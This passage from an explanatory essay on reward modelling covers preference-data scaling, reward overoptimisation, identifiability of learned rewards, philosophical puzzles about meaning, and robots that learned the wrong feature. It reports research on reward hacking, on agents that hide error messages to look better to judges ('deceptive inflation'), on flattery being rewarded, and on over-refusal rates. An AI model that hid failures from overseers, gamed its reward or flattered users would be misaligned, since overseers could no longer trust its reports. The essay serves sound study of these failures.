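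The dataset's contents also limit what it can show about value concepts. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of it, and Liu and colleagues classify three quarters of the pairs as objective and only 6% as highly controversial. Their annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Even then, the best labelling procedure agreed with the verified human labels less often on subjective pairs (84%) than on objective ones (93%).

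In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how more data and larger models affect different kinds of judgement. They took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, used the site's votes as labels, and trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. As the data grew, the models steadily improved at spotting answers with deliberate flaws, such as inserted factual errors. On questions with a correct answer, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve. On subjective preferences, none of the three showed a lasting benefit from more data.

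Their results on answer length show that a large dataset can correct a network's bias toward longer answers. Longer answers tend to get more votes on StackExchange. Early in training, the network was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The network first learned a shortcut that fitted most cases, then spent the rest of its training learning the exceptions, which it could do because the data included them.

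Wang and colleagues suspect that scores on the subjective tests stagnated because some judges like long, heavily formatted answers, while the network had learned to give length and formatting less weight. After correction for these two features, the largest network scored higher than the mid-sized one on most of these tests, but more training data still brought no improvement. They conclude that progress on subjective judgements depends more on better annotation and better models of preference than on the amount of data.

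Many developers since then have used far less data. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs. *RightDiff* (2026) starts with about 109,000 pairs and uses 50,000 for initial training, then 5,000 for reinforcement learning. Those 5,000 are borderline cases, which the reward model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Some pairs require no annotator. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a text reward model that learned to prefer the real continuation of a web page to one taken from elsewhere. The number of comparisons is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what made each choice.

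### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs does not measure how much a developer can gain by optimising against its scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, devised a way to measure this without paying people to judge every output. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to label comparisons, and trained a smaller "proxy" reward model on those labels. They then optimised against the proxy while tracking the gold score.

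In overoptimisation, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score rises, levels off and then falls. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gain in gold score follows d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α measures the initial benefit and β the rate at which it erodes. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-N sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5, although the proxy score may still be rising.

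The coefficients improved predictably with the size of the proxy, but Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. They also found that a penalty for drifting from the original model did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. In their experiments, the penalty was no more effective than stopping early, which somewhat weakens the theoretical case for it.

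Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, the formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. The likely cause of overoptimization in both approaches is the limited set of comparisons they rely on.

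### How the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues show that with M preference comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the greatest reward gain grows in proportion to √min(log M, K). They prove this by bounding the gain separately in terms of log M and K.

Begin with the divergence. Suppose a policy chooses among responses without any information about their rewards. The reward R of its choice is then a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and for any positive number t the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²s²/2). A standard inequality states how far a new policy can raise the average of any quantity f:

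average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the old policy).

Setting f = t(R − μ) and dividing by t gives a gain of at most K/t + ts²/2 for every t > 0. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K). A policy that stays close to its starting point therefore cannot improve much, even if the rewards are exact.

Even if the policy can drift without limit, the amount of data limits the gain. Only compared responses that suit the prompt can help, and there are on average at most 2pM of them, where p is the fraction of responses that suit the prompt. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the largest amount by which the reward of any of these responses exceeds the mean, or zero if none does. Since e^(tZ) is at most one plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over these responses, its expected value is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and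 choosing the best t as before gives an upper bound on the gain of s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This bound grows slowly with M, just as the highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is not much higher than the highest of a thousand.

This argument doesn't depend on how the developer trains the reward model, so under these assumptions no algorithm can beat the limit. Aouad and colleagues also show that an algorithm can come close to it. They pick about √(2M) responses, compare every pair among them once, and rank the responses by their share of wins. When M and K are large, this achieves at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the limit, even with noisy labels.

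Under this law, the amount of optimisation, K, should grow in step with log M, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N sampling, K is close to log N − 1, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons can choose among about ten times as many responses.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used the reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold judge. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score.

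For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) fitted the ten measurements with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A curve based on √M reached 0.803, and a straight line in M reached 0.571. The logarithmic slowdown persisted in the larger proxies, with noisy labels, and under an idealised form of reinforcement learning. The square root is less certain, because plain log M scored 0.990 for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when that proxy's labels were noisy. The square root improved the fit by a statistically clear margin only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

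Increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55. A gain proportional to √(ln M) would therefore grow by a factor of 1.4, compared with 22 for a gain proportional to √M. The fitted curves also have a constant term, which changes the factor of 1.4. Regardless of that constant, repeating the improvement from the 500-fold increase would require √(ln M) to rise by the same amount again, to 4.57. That would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times as many as the largest run had.

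It is doubtful how far this carries over to human values. The gold judge is a single network that applies one standard throughout, whereas a crowd of annotators may use "harm" in several senses. The noisy labels did not reproduce that kind of disagreement, because the third or so that differed from the gold judge's choices did so at random and could not suggest a different meaning. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a small network learns to imitate a large one. All the proxies also came from one model family, Qwen3, so the experiment does not show how much data goes into offsetting any values a base model starts with.

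A more basic difficulty is that the number of comparisons and the variety of subjects increased together, so the main experiment cannot separate their effects. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons at every size, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered all 1,000. If variety accounts for most of the improvement, 300,000 comparisons about two prompts might be hardly better than 600, and a few thousand spread over 1,000 prompts might do nearly as well as the full set. The results on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF make this plausible, but settling it would require another experiment that holds M fixed and varies the number of prompts.

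The law is best taken as a good description of diminishing returns in this setting, because its close fit does not confirm the theory behind it. The test prompts and their responses were all new to the proxies, so any gains on them came from generalisation, which the theory represents only with the crude parameter p. The rewards were also not normally distributed for the four prompts the researchers examined.

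### What an average conceals

Most of these curves plot accuracy or reward averaged over many kinds of question, so a curve can rise while a reward model gets worse at one kind. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter network on three existing datasets of very different sizes. The table gives its accuracy without their StackExchange training, corrected for length and formatting.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Harmlessness (RMB) | Mathematics (RM-Bench) | Mean of the two |
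|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 69.4% | 72.8% | 71.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 69.6% | 73.7% | 71.6% |
| RLHFlow mixture | 800,000 | 60.5% | 87.8% | 74.1% |

The mean score rises by three points from the smallest dataset to the largest, while the harmlessness score falls by nine. Size alone did not cause this, because the three datasets also differ in content. Without the correction for style, the fall in harmlessness is about five points, and scores on another safety test, from RewardBench, barely change. Even so, a developer who chose by the mean alone would have picked the reward model that was worst at recognising harmless answers.

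The composition of the largest dataset offers a partial explanation. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports that the RLHFlow mixture has about 796,000 pairs, of which 26,874 (3.4%) come from PKU-SafeRLHF. On a held-out sample with the same composition, a reward model could fall from 90% accuracy to chance on those safety pairs and lose only 1.4 points of overall accuracy. The gain in overall accuracy from doubling the data once could offset that loss and hide it.

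Separate scores for each value concept would help, but even a "harmlessness" score averages over different kinds of request. When Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter network on StackExchange votes, its errors on RMB's harmlessness questions grew with more data. On a second benchmark, the network remained good at recognising responses to dangerous requests, but late in training it became worse on requests that only look dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. They suggest that it had come to treat answers to such questions as knowledge that someone might misuse. If so, what it scored as harmful had shifted towards answers that raise the risk of injury, even though its training data consisted of votes on answers to mostly technical questions.

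*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) reports a similar divergence in models that read both images and text, measured on the finished model instead of a reward model. The average safety score was 87.9 with 1,000 preference examples and 95.9 with 20,000, and the full dataset added only one more point. Over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, had risen from 4.1 to a peak of 8.9 by 20,000 examples, then fell to 6.3 on the full dataset. The later examples appear to have taught the model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, so the safety score alone would understate the benefit of collecting more than 20,000.

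When two possible meanings of a concept differ on only a few cases within a single category, it is even harder to detect which one a reward model has learned. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of its Llama 2 data as a test set. If a reward model misjudged harm only in cases where consent matters, and those cases made up 2% of such a set, its accuracy would fall by at most two points. At an accuracy of 80%, chance alone can move the score on a set of that size by 2.5 points in either direction.

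## What no number of comparisons can settle

A test set of 1,000 comparisons is too small to reveal a mistake about consent, but a developer could collect more. Even if annotators judged every possible pair so often that the developer knew exactly what share of them preferred each response, two different reward functions might still predict the same shares for every pair. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Most are identifiable only up to certain differences. Some of these differences have no effect on what an AI system does, but others would make a safe system dangerous.

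### Scores that float from prompt to prompt

The simplest ambiguity arises because annotators compare two responses to the same prompt x, and only the difference between the scores matters. Any number c(x) that depends on the prompt alone therefore cancels:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

In the bank robbery example, training ended with the refusal at 1.2 and the advice at −0.5. Scores of 101.2 and 99.5 would fit the comparison equally well. A network could give every answer about robbery a score near 100 and every answer about gardening a score near 0 without making any comparison less probable.

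This is harmless as long as the developer uses the scores only to choose among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-N sampling still picks the same response. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). The constant multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one. But the constant can cause errors when someone compares scores across prompts. For example, a filter that blocks every response with a score below zero would let through the robbery advice, which scores 99.5.

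*ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about subject matter, that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the reward in RLHF is only "partially identified" and warns against treating it as a measure of welfare. According to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the usual remedy is to fix the scale by convention or to interpret the scores only as rankings.

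Another remedy is to ask annotators for absolute judgements as well as comparisons. The reward model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, so that reactions to the same response can vary. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every preference probability unchanged. Adding two absolute judgements is enough to determine them. Suppose annotators also say whether each response is at least acceptable, a threshold of −1, and whether it is good, a threshold of 1. If 84% put a response above the first threshold and 16% put it above the second, the thresholds lie one standard deviation either side of the mean, so the mean must be 0 and the standard deviation 1.

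### Rewards for sequences of steps

An AI agent takes many steps to carry out a task, and annotators may judge the whole sequence. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what such judgements determine about the rewards. In their setting, each step from state s to state s′ by action a earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at each later step discounted by a further factor of γ.

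The invariance partition groups together reward functions that would produce identical data. Even unlimited data can identify only the group containing the right function, not which member it is. A second partition groups together functions that give the same result for whatever the developer wants to compute, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if every group in the first partition fits inside a single group in the second, because every function that fits the data then gives the same answer.

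Potential shaping is an example of a harmless ambiguity. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the rewards to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so the potentials of intermediate states cancel out. Suppose a customer wants to end a contract, and an agent can either ask for confirmation first or end it at once. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be −10 while the agent waits for confirmation and 0 otherwise.

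| Step or sequence | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation | −1 | −10 |
| Cancel after confirmation | 5 | 15 |
| Return from asking, then cancelling | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Return from cancelling at once | 2 | 2 |

Under either set of rewards, an annotator comparing the two complete sequences has a probability of σ(1.5), or 0.82, of preferring the one with confirmation. Someone who read the reshaped rewards as a statement of values would conclude that asking permission is a serious offence. But the best policy is the same under both sets, because asking first has the higher return in each column.

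The equivalence can fail when circumstances change. Suppose a fifth of customers start to hang up when asked, which never happened in training, and the learned reward for hanging up is zero in both cases. Asking first now has a return of 2.6 under the original rewards and 0.8 under the reshaped ones. The agent with the reshaped rewards will cancel contracts without asking.

Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete sequences determine every return up to a single constant. These comparisons cannot detect potential shaping that uses the same potential at every starting state, and they cannot determine the rewards of steps the agent can never reach. The result assumes that some comparisons are between sequences with different starting points. Chatbot data usually lack such comparisons, so a separate constant remains unknown for each prompt. Noisy comparisons of fragments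 determine the reward for every possible step, because a fragment can be a single step or even an empty sequence. In the example, annotators would choose asking over an empty sequence 27% of the time under the original rewards and almost never under the reshaped ones.

These results depend on annotators making mistakes. If they never erred, their choices would reveal only the order of the returns, not the distances between them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0, while a risky one loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some amount. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11, because it then averages 0.5, but worse if the win is worth 9, because it then averages −0.5. In both cases a flawless annotator ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above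 the loss, so no number of these comparisons can show whether to take the risk.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the missing information can be recovered from how often annotators make errors, but only slowly. An annotator would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 judgements if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Telling these rates apart takes tens of thousands of judgements of a single pair. It also requires errors to follow the model exactly, and if annotators made mistakes 1% of the time through inattention, those mistakes would hide the difference. Asking people whether they would take the gamble is far more efficient. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles determine the returns except for their zero point and unit, which is enough to find the best policy.

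Most kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues examined are enough to find the best policy if the environment doesn't change, with noiseless comparisons as the main exception. Far fewer kinds are enough in a new environment. Suppose a piece of medical advice leaves one user in ten injured. One reward function gives 1 for a good outcome and −9 for an injury, while another gives −1 for a good outcome and 9 for an injury. Both average 0. In a different group of users, half of whom are injured, the first averages −4 and the second 4. Data that reflect only the average over outcomes can't distinguish these functions, and Skalse and colleagues prove that such data leave the average reward in a changed environment essentially unconstrained. Comparisons can avoid this problem if annotators see what happened, but annotators of chatbot answers see only the text and must imagine its effects.

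### Outcomes or decisions

So far, annotators have compared sequences by the sum of the rewards in them, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They suggest that people compare regret instead, meaning how far a sequence falls short of the best that the agent could have done. If V*(s) is the return that an ideal agent would get from state s onwards, then, in an environment without chance or discounting,

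regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)).

They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends before the crash. In the second, it swerves away from an imminent crash and only scrapes the wall. Say a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash −100. The first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second −5, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first. But the first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The scrape in the second clip was unavoidable, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. Most people would surely prefer the second clip.

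What unlimited comparisons can determine depends on whether people compare clips by regret or by partial return. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons by regret always determine the set of best policies, even if annotators never err. In the gamble, annotators who compare by regret favour the risky action whenever it was the right decision, even when it loses. Comparisons by partial return give no such guarantee, and noise does not always help. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward gives it 1 point per step, so it will avoid the goal for ever. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the change. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also states that the regret model has better identifiability.

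The arbitrary constant added to the scores is harmless for a chatbot that writes a single reply. But if a developer sums the scores of all replies in a conversation, the constant affects whether the chatbot gains by keeping the user talking.

Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from online workers about a delivery game on a grid. The regret model predicted these preferences better than partial return did, and led to better policies. Results from a delivery game are weak evidence about moral judgement, and the regret model assumes that annotators can recognise the best course of action, which is hard in a subject like tax law. The researchers suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

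If a drunk driver narrowly misses a cyclist, an annotator who judges outcomes sees no harm, while one who judges decisions condemns the driver. Both may care equally about injuries, but a reward model built on the wrong assumption about what each annotator is judging would represent their disagreement as a difference in values.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Annotators may also lack relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an annotator who sees only part of a sequence, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the option with the higher expected return under that belief. Ordinary training treats the annotator as having seen everything, so the reward model learns how good a sequence looks to the annotator, which can differ from how good it is.

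In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. When an installation fails and its errors are hidden, the log shows nothing, and the judge may suppose that the agent never tried. If the judge is too trusting, the learned reward is highest for a policy of hiding errors, which they call deceptive inflation. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, and the judge is too suspicious. The agent then learns to produce a long record that the judge would rather not read, which they call overjustification. They prove that a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

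Lang and colleagues show that modeling the judge's beliefs and correcting for them may not be enough, even when those beliefs are known perfectly. Let G list the true return of every possible sequence, and let B be a matrix that turns these returns into the return the judge would expect after each possible observation. Comparisons reveal B · G up to a constant. So if B · G′ = 0 and some reward function could produce G′, adding G′ to G does not affect any of the judge's choices.

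For example, a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the judge considers the two cases equally likely, and the true returns are 6 with messages on and 4 with messages off. The comparisons can be used to infer only the average, 5. Returns of −90 with messages on and 100 with messages off have the same average, and an agent trained on those returns would switch off error messages at every opportunity.

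With simulated judges, correcting for beliefs produced the best policy in three of four settings, whereas ordinary training did so in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity remained. In the second example, no ambiguity remains, because returns must be sums of rewards for individual states, which rules out every G′ except zero. Where ambiguity remains, more verdicts from the same poorly informed judge cannot reduce it, but a few from someone with access to the full record could help.

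### Values and mistakes

Lang and colleagues allow the judge to hold mistaken beliefs, but assume the judge tends to choose whatever seems better under those beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

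Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann build three explanations that fit a person's behaviour perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
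- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

Comparisons alone can't establish whether an annotator usually chooses the response they value more or the one they value less. Suppose an annotator chooses the refusal over the robbery advice 85% of the time. They might value the refusal at 1.2 and the advice at −0.5, and usually choose the one they value more. Or they might value the refusal at −1.2 and the advice at 0.5, and usually choose the one they value less. Both explanations predict the same 85%, and every other comparison can be explained in the same two ways. The Bradley-Terry model rules out the second explanation by assuming that people tend to choose what they value more.

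Scientists usually rule out absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour can be used to generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three absurd pairs need only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as possible. For any sensible pair, reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it gives an opposite pair that produces the same behaviour and is hardly more complex, so we can't even tell whether a person is for or against something by preferring simplicity.

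Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair has to record all this as error. They call this part of their case a conjecture, and it is easier to attack than the rest. The sensible pair may be very complex and still be the simplest program that generates human behaviour, if the brain really contains something like wants and faulty reasoning. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that same program.

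Physicists still rely on simplicity even though one can also construct absurd theories in physics, such as a law that events happen exactly as they do. This objection has some force against the conjecture, but it doesn't answer the problem of the opposite pair. Physicists can tolerate two theories that predict the same events, but a developer who chose the wrong member of the pair would maximise the reverse of what people want, which would be a disaster.

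Inspecting how people reach their decisions might help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in poker against Bob. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. To use this difference, an observer must already know which processes in Alice's head represent the cards and which represent Bob's mood.

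People can nonetheless distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make, and they often agree. Nobody thinks that the experiment revealed a desire to spend according to one's social security number. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Their result is therefore best read as showing that such assumptions are needed to infer what people want from what they choose. The Bradley-Terry model relies on a crude assumption, that every consistent tendency in the annotators' choices reflects something they value. If they consistently choose flattering answers, the reward model learns to score flattery highly, whether or not they would consider it good on reflection.

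### Grue, quus and harm

Philosophers have found the same difficulty in the meanings of ordinary words. *Nelson Goodman*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the "new riddle of induction". Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well. But that claim predicts that the first emerald examined after t will be blue.

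Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the language one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time instead.

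We could define an act as "hurm" if it occurs before the end of 2026 and is harmful, or occurs later and is harmless. Every comparison collected about acts up to that date fits "harm" and "hurm" equally well. A less contrived reading of "harm" counts injuries to people already alive but ignores injuries to people not yet born. If no comparison in the dataset involves future generations, the data can't distinguish this reading from the ordinary one, though the two could give different answers about where to bury toxic waste that will leak in 2200.

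Goodman's problem is about which conclusion the evidence supports. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised the more radical question of whether there is a right conclusion at all. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a person who has never added numbers larger than 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. If so, the person should answer 5 to keep using the word in the same way.

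Kripke called the suggestion "absolutely wild", but held that if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false. The sceptic grants the person perfect knowledge of every past use and thought. A general rule learned at school doesn't help, because its words can be reinterpreted in the same way. The person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't help either. Dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add, and the sceptic can redefine "quus" to differ from addition only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes, but the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine which answers are correct.

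For "harm", the sceptic could propose a reading that agrees with the usual one for acts with up to a million victims and treats anything larger as harmless. Annotators could reject this reading at once if asked, so it is not very troubling. Kripke's argument is more troubling for cases where annotators have no disposition to answer one way or the other, or only an unreliable one. If they have never thought about whether it is harmful to delete a chatbot that imitates somebody's dead husband, and would answer differently depending on the wording, their past use of "harm" may contain no answer for a reward model to find. When they do have a firm tendency, someone still has to decide whether it reflects what they mean by "harm" or a mistake in how they apply the word. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is similar, but concerns what people want rather than what they mean.

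### What rules out the strange readings

The philosopher David Lewis suggested that some properties are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities between things, and that a word means, roughly, the most natural property that fits its use. *Natural Properties*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists contrasting pairs in which green is more natural than grue and plus more natural than quus. This solves the problem of "hurm". But the list also ranks being a cappuccino as less natural than being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules, and people have no difficulty meaning cappuccino. Harm is probably closer to cappuccino in naturalness. It is unclear whether injury, injury without consent or raised risk of injury is the most natural property, and if it turned out to be plain injury, that would be a poor reason to ignore consent.

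Simplicity has a similar weakness. A learner that prefers short rules will avoid "hurm" if its internal language makes "harm" shorter. But the same preference can lead it to learn plain injury when the intended concept is injury without consent, because plain injury is simpler. Kripke's sceptic also objects that simplicity can help to choose between two theories about a fact but cannot supply the fact.

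Goodman's own solution relied on shared practice. People have used "green" in successful predictions for centuries and have never used "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (published online in 2022) argues that this fails to solve the riddle. Kripke also turned to the community. He argued, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, that no behavioural, mental or social fact determines what a speaker means, but he thought the community could still justify talk about meaning. Shared practice gives a developer people to consult when a new case arises, which is a more modest benefit but a more useful one. It helps less in advance, because the practice may not yet cover the case and annotators who use the same word may use it differently.

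Built-in learning biases are the most promising reply for reward models. Any learner that generalises must favour some readings before seeing any data, and Armstrong and Mindermann's shared assumptions are a bias of this kind. A reward model gets most of its biases from its base model, which was trained on a great deal of human text about harm and presumably very little about hurm. This may explain why absurd readings seldom appear in practice. These biases don't answer Kripke, since a bias towards a reading can't make that reading correct. Nor do they ensure that the network's bias matches people's on subtler questions such as consent.

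### What more varied cases would change

A developer can ask whether two candidate readings or reward functions make different predictions on any possible comparison, however unusual. If they do, the developer can tell them apart by choosing different cases. A tattoo separates the reading of harm as injury from the reading of harm as injury without consent, because the person being tattooed has agreed to it. Comparing clips of different lengths reveals a constant added to the reward at every step, and comparing answers to different prompts reveals a constant added to one prompt's scores.

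Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. More comparisons from the same data also can't separate confounded features, which always occur together in that data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states conditions under which a learner can use data from several environments to separate the features that matter from those that don't. One condition is that the relevant features affect the reward in the same way in every environment. That is doubtful for a value concept such as harm if the same insult counts as harm in an office and as entertainment in a comedy club.

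A single later example can refute any one grue-like reading, but after any finite number of examples, infinitely many others remain that diverge later. "Hurm" is therefore identifiable in principle, since unlimited data would include acts from every year. But a real dataset is finite, whether it holds a thousand comparisons or forty million, and how the learner generalizes beyond it depends entirely on its biases.

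If no comparison would distinguish the candidates, the developer needs a fuller record when the judge can't see the relevant events, and an assumption about people when a choice could express either a value or a mistake. The case of the deleted chatbot may require a decision instead. If annotators have no settled view on it, asking them a thousand times will produce an exact percentage, but that percentage may depend mostly on how the developer worded the question.

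## Which cases tell rival meanings apart

Even a large dataset may contain few diagnostic cases, on which rival readings disagree, because properties tend to occur together. In red-teaming data, for example, the safer of two answers may usually also be the more polite one. When features are confounded like this, we can tell from the labels that annotators care about at least one of them, but not which. If the safer answer is also more polite in 99% of pairs, only 100 of 10,000 comparisons help us tell a preference for safety from a preference for politeness.

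### Robots that learned the wrong feature

Confounding is easiest to study in simulated robots because researchers can write the true reward and check the learned one against it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave robot arms three tasks: touching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They trained an expert on the true reward, then replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to produce recordings of varying quality. Comparing every recording with every other gave 780 comparisons from 40 recordings, 7,140 from 120, and 52,326 from 324. They labeled each comparison using the true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes.

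The reward model received a list of features for each moment of a recording. Some, such as the distance from the fingertip to the target, determined the true reward. The rest, such as how fast the joints turned, were distractors.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs (52,326 comparisons) | Success with 780 comparisons | With 7,140 | With 52,326 | With the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
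| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models did very well on held-out pairs, but most of the robots trained on their scores failed. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This caused little error on the recordings, where speeds were moderate, but the optimiser could raise the speed far beyond the recorded range, until the speed term outweighed all the others. The learned reward gave the spinning robot 45.0 and the expert 3.4, while the true reward gave them −42.7 and −5.6. The robot's performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractor features removed.

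It did not help the feeding robot, whose network had learned to use a relevant feature in the wrong way. In nearly every recording, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face. The network learned to reward movement in that direction, and nothing in the data trained it to stop doing so at the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This case is closer to the three readings of "harm", which all involve injury but treat it differently.

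Tien and colleagues conclude that more data did not solve the problem, although it did raise the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%. The largest dataset had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many recordings, all based on one expert, so the experiment varied the data less than it seems to. In a further task, which rewards a simulated cheetah mainly for running fast, 780 comparisons were too few but 7,140 were enough to learn a roughly correct reward, which suggests that ordinary comparisons can work when there is only one feature to find.

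Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of failure. When the simulated annotators made mistakes, some networks with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs produced robots that performed worse than those from networks with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

### Shortcuts in language reward models

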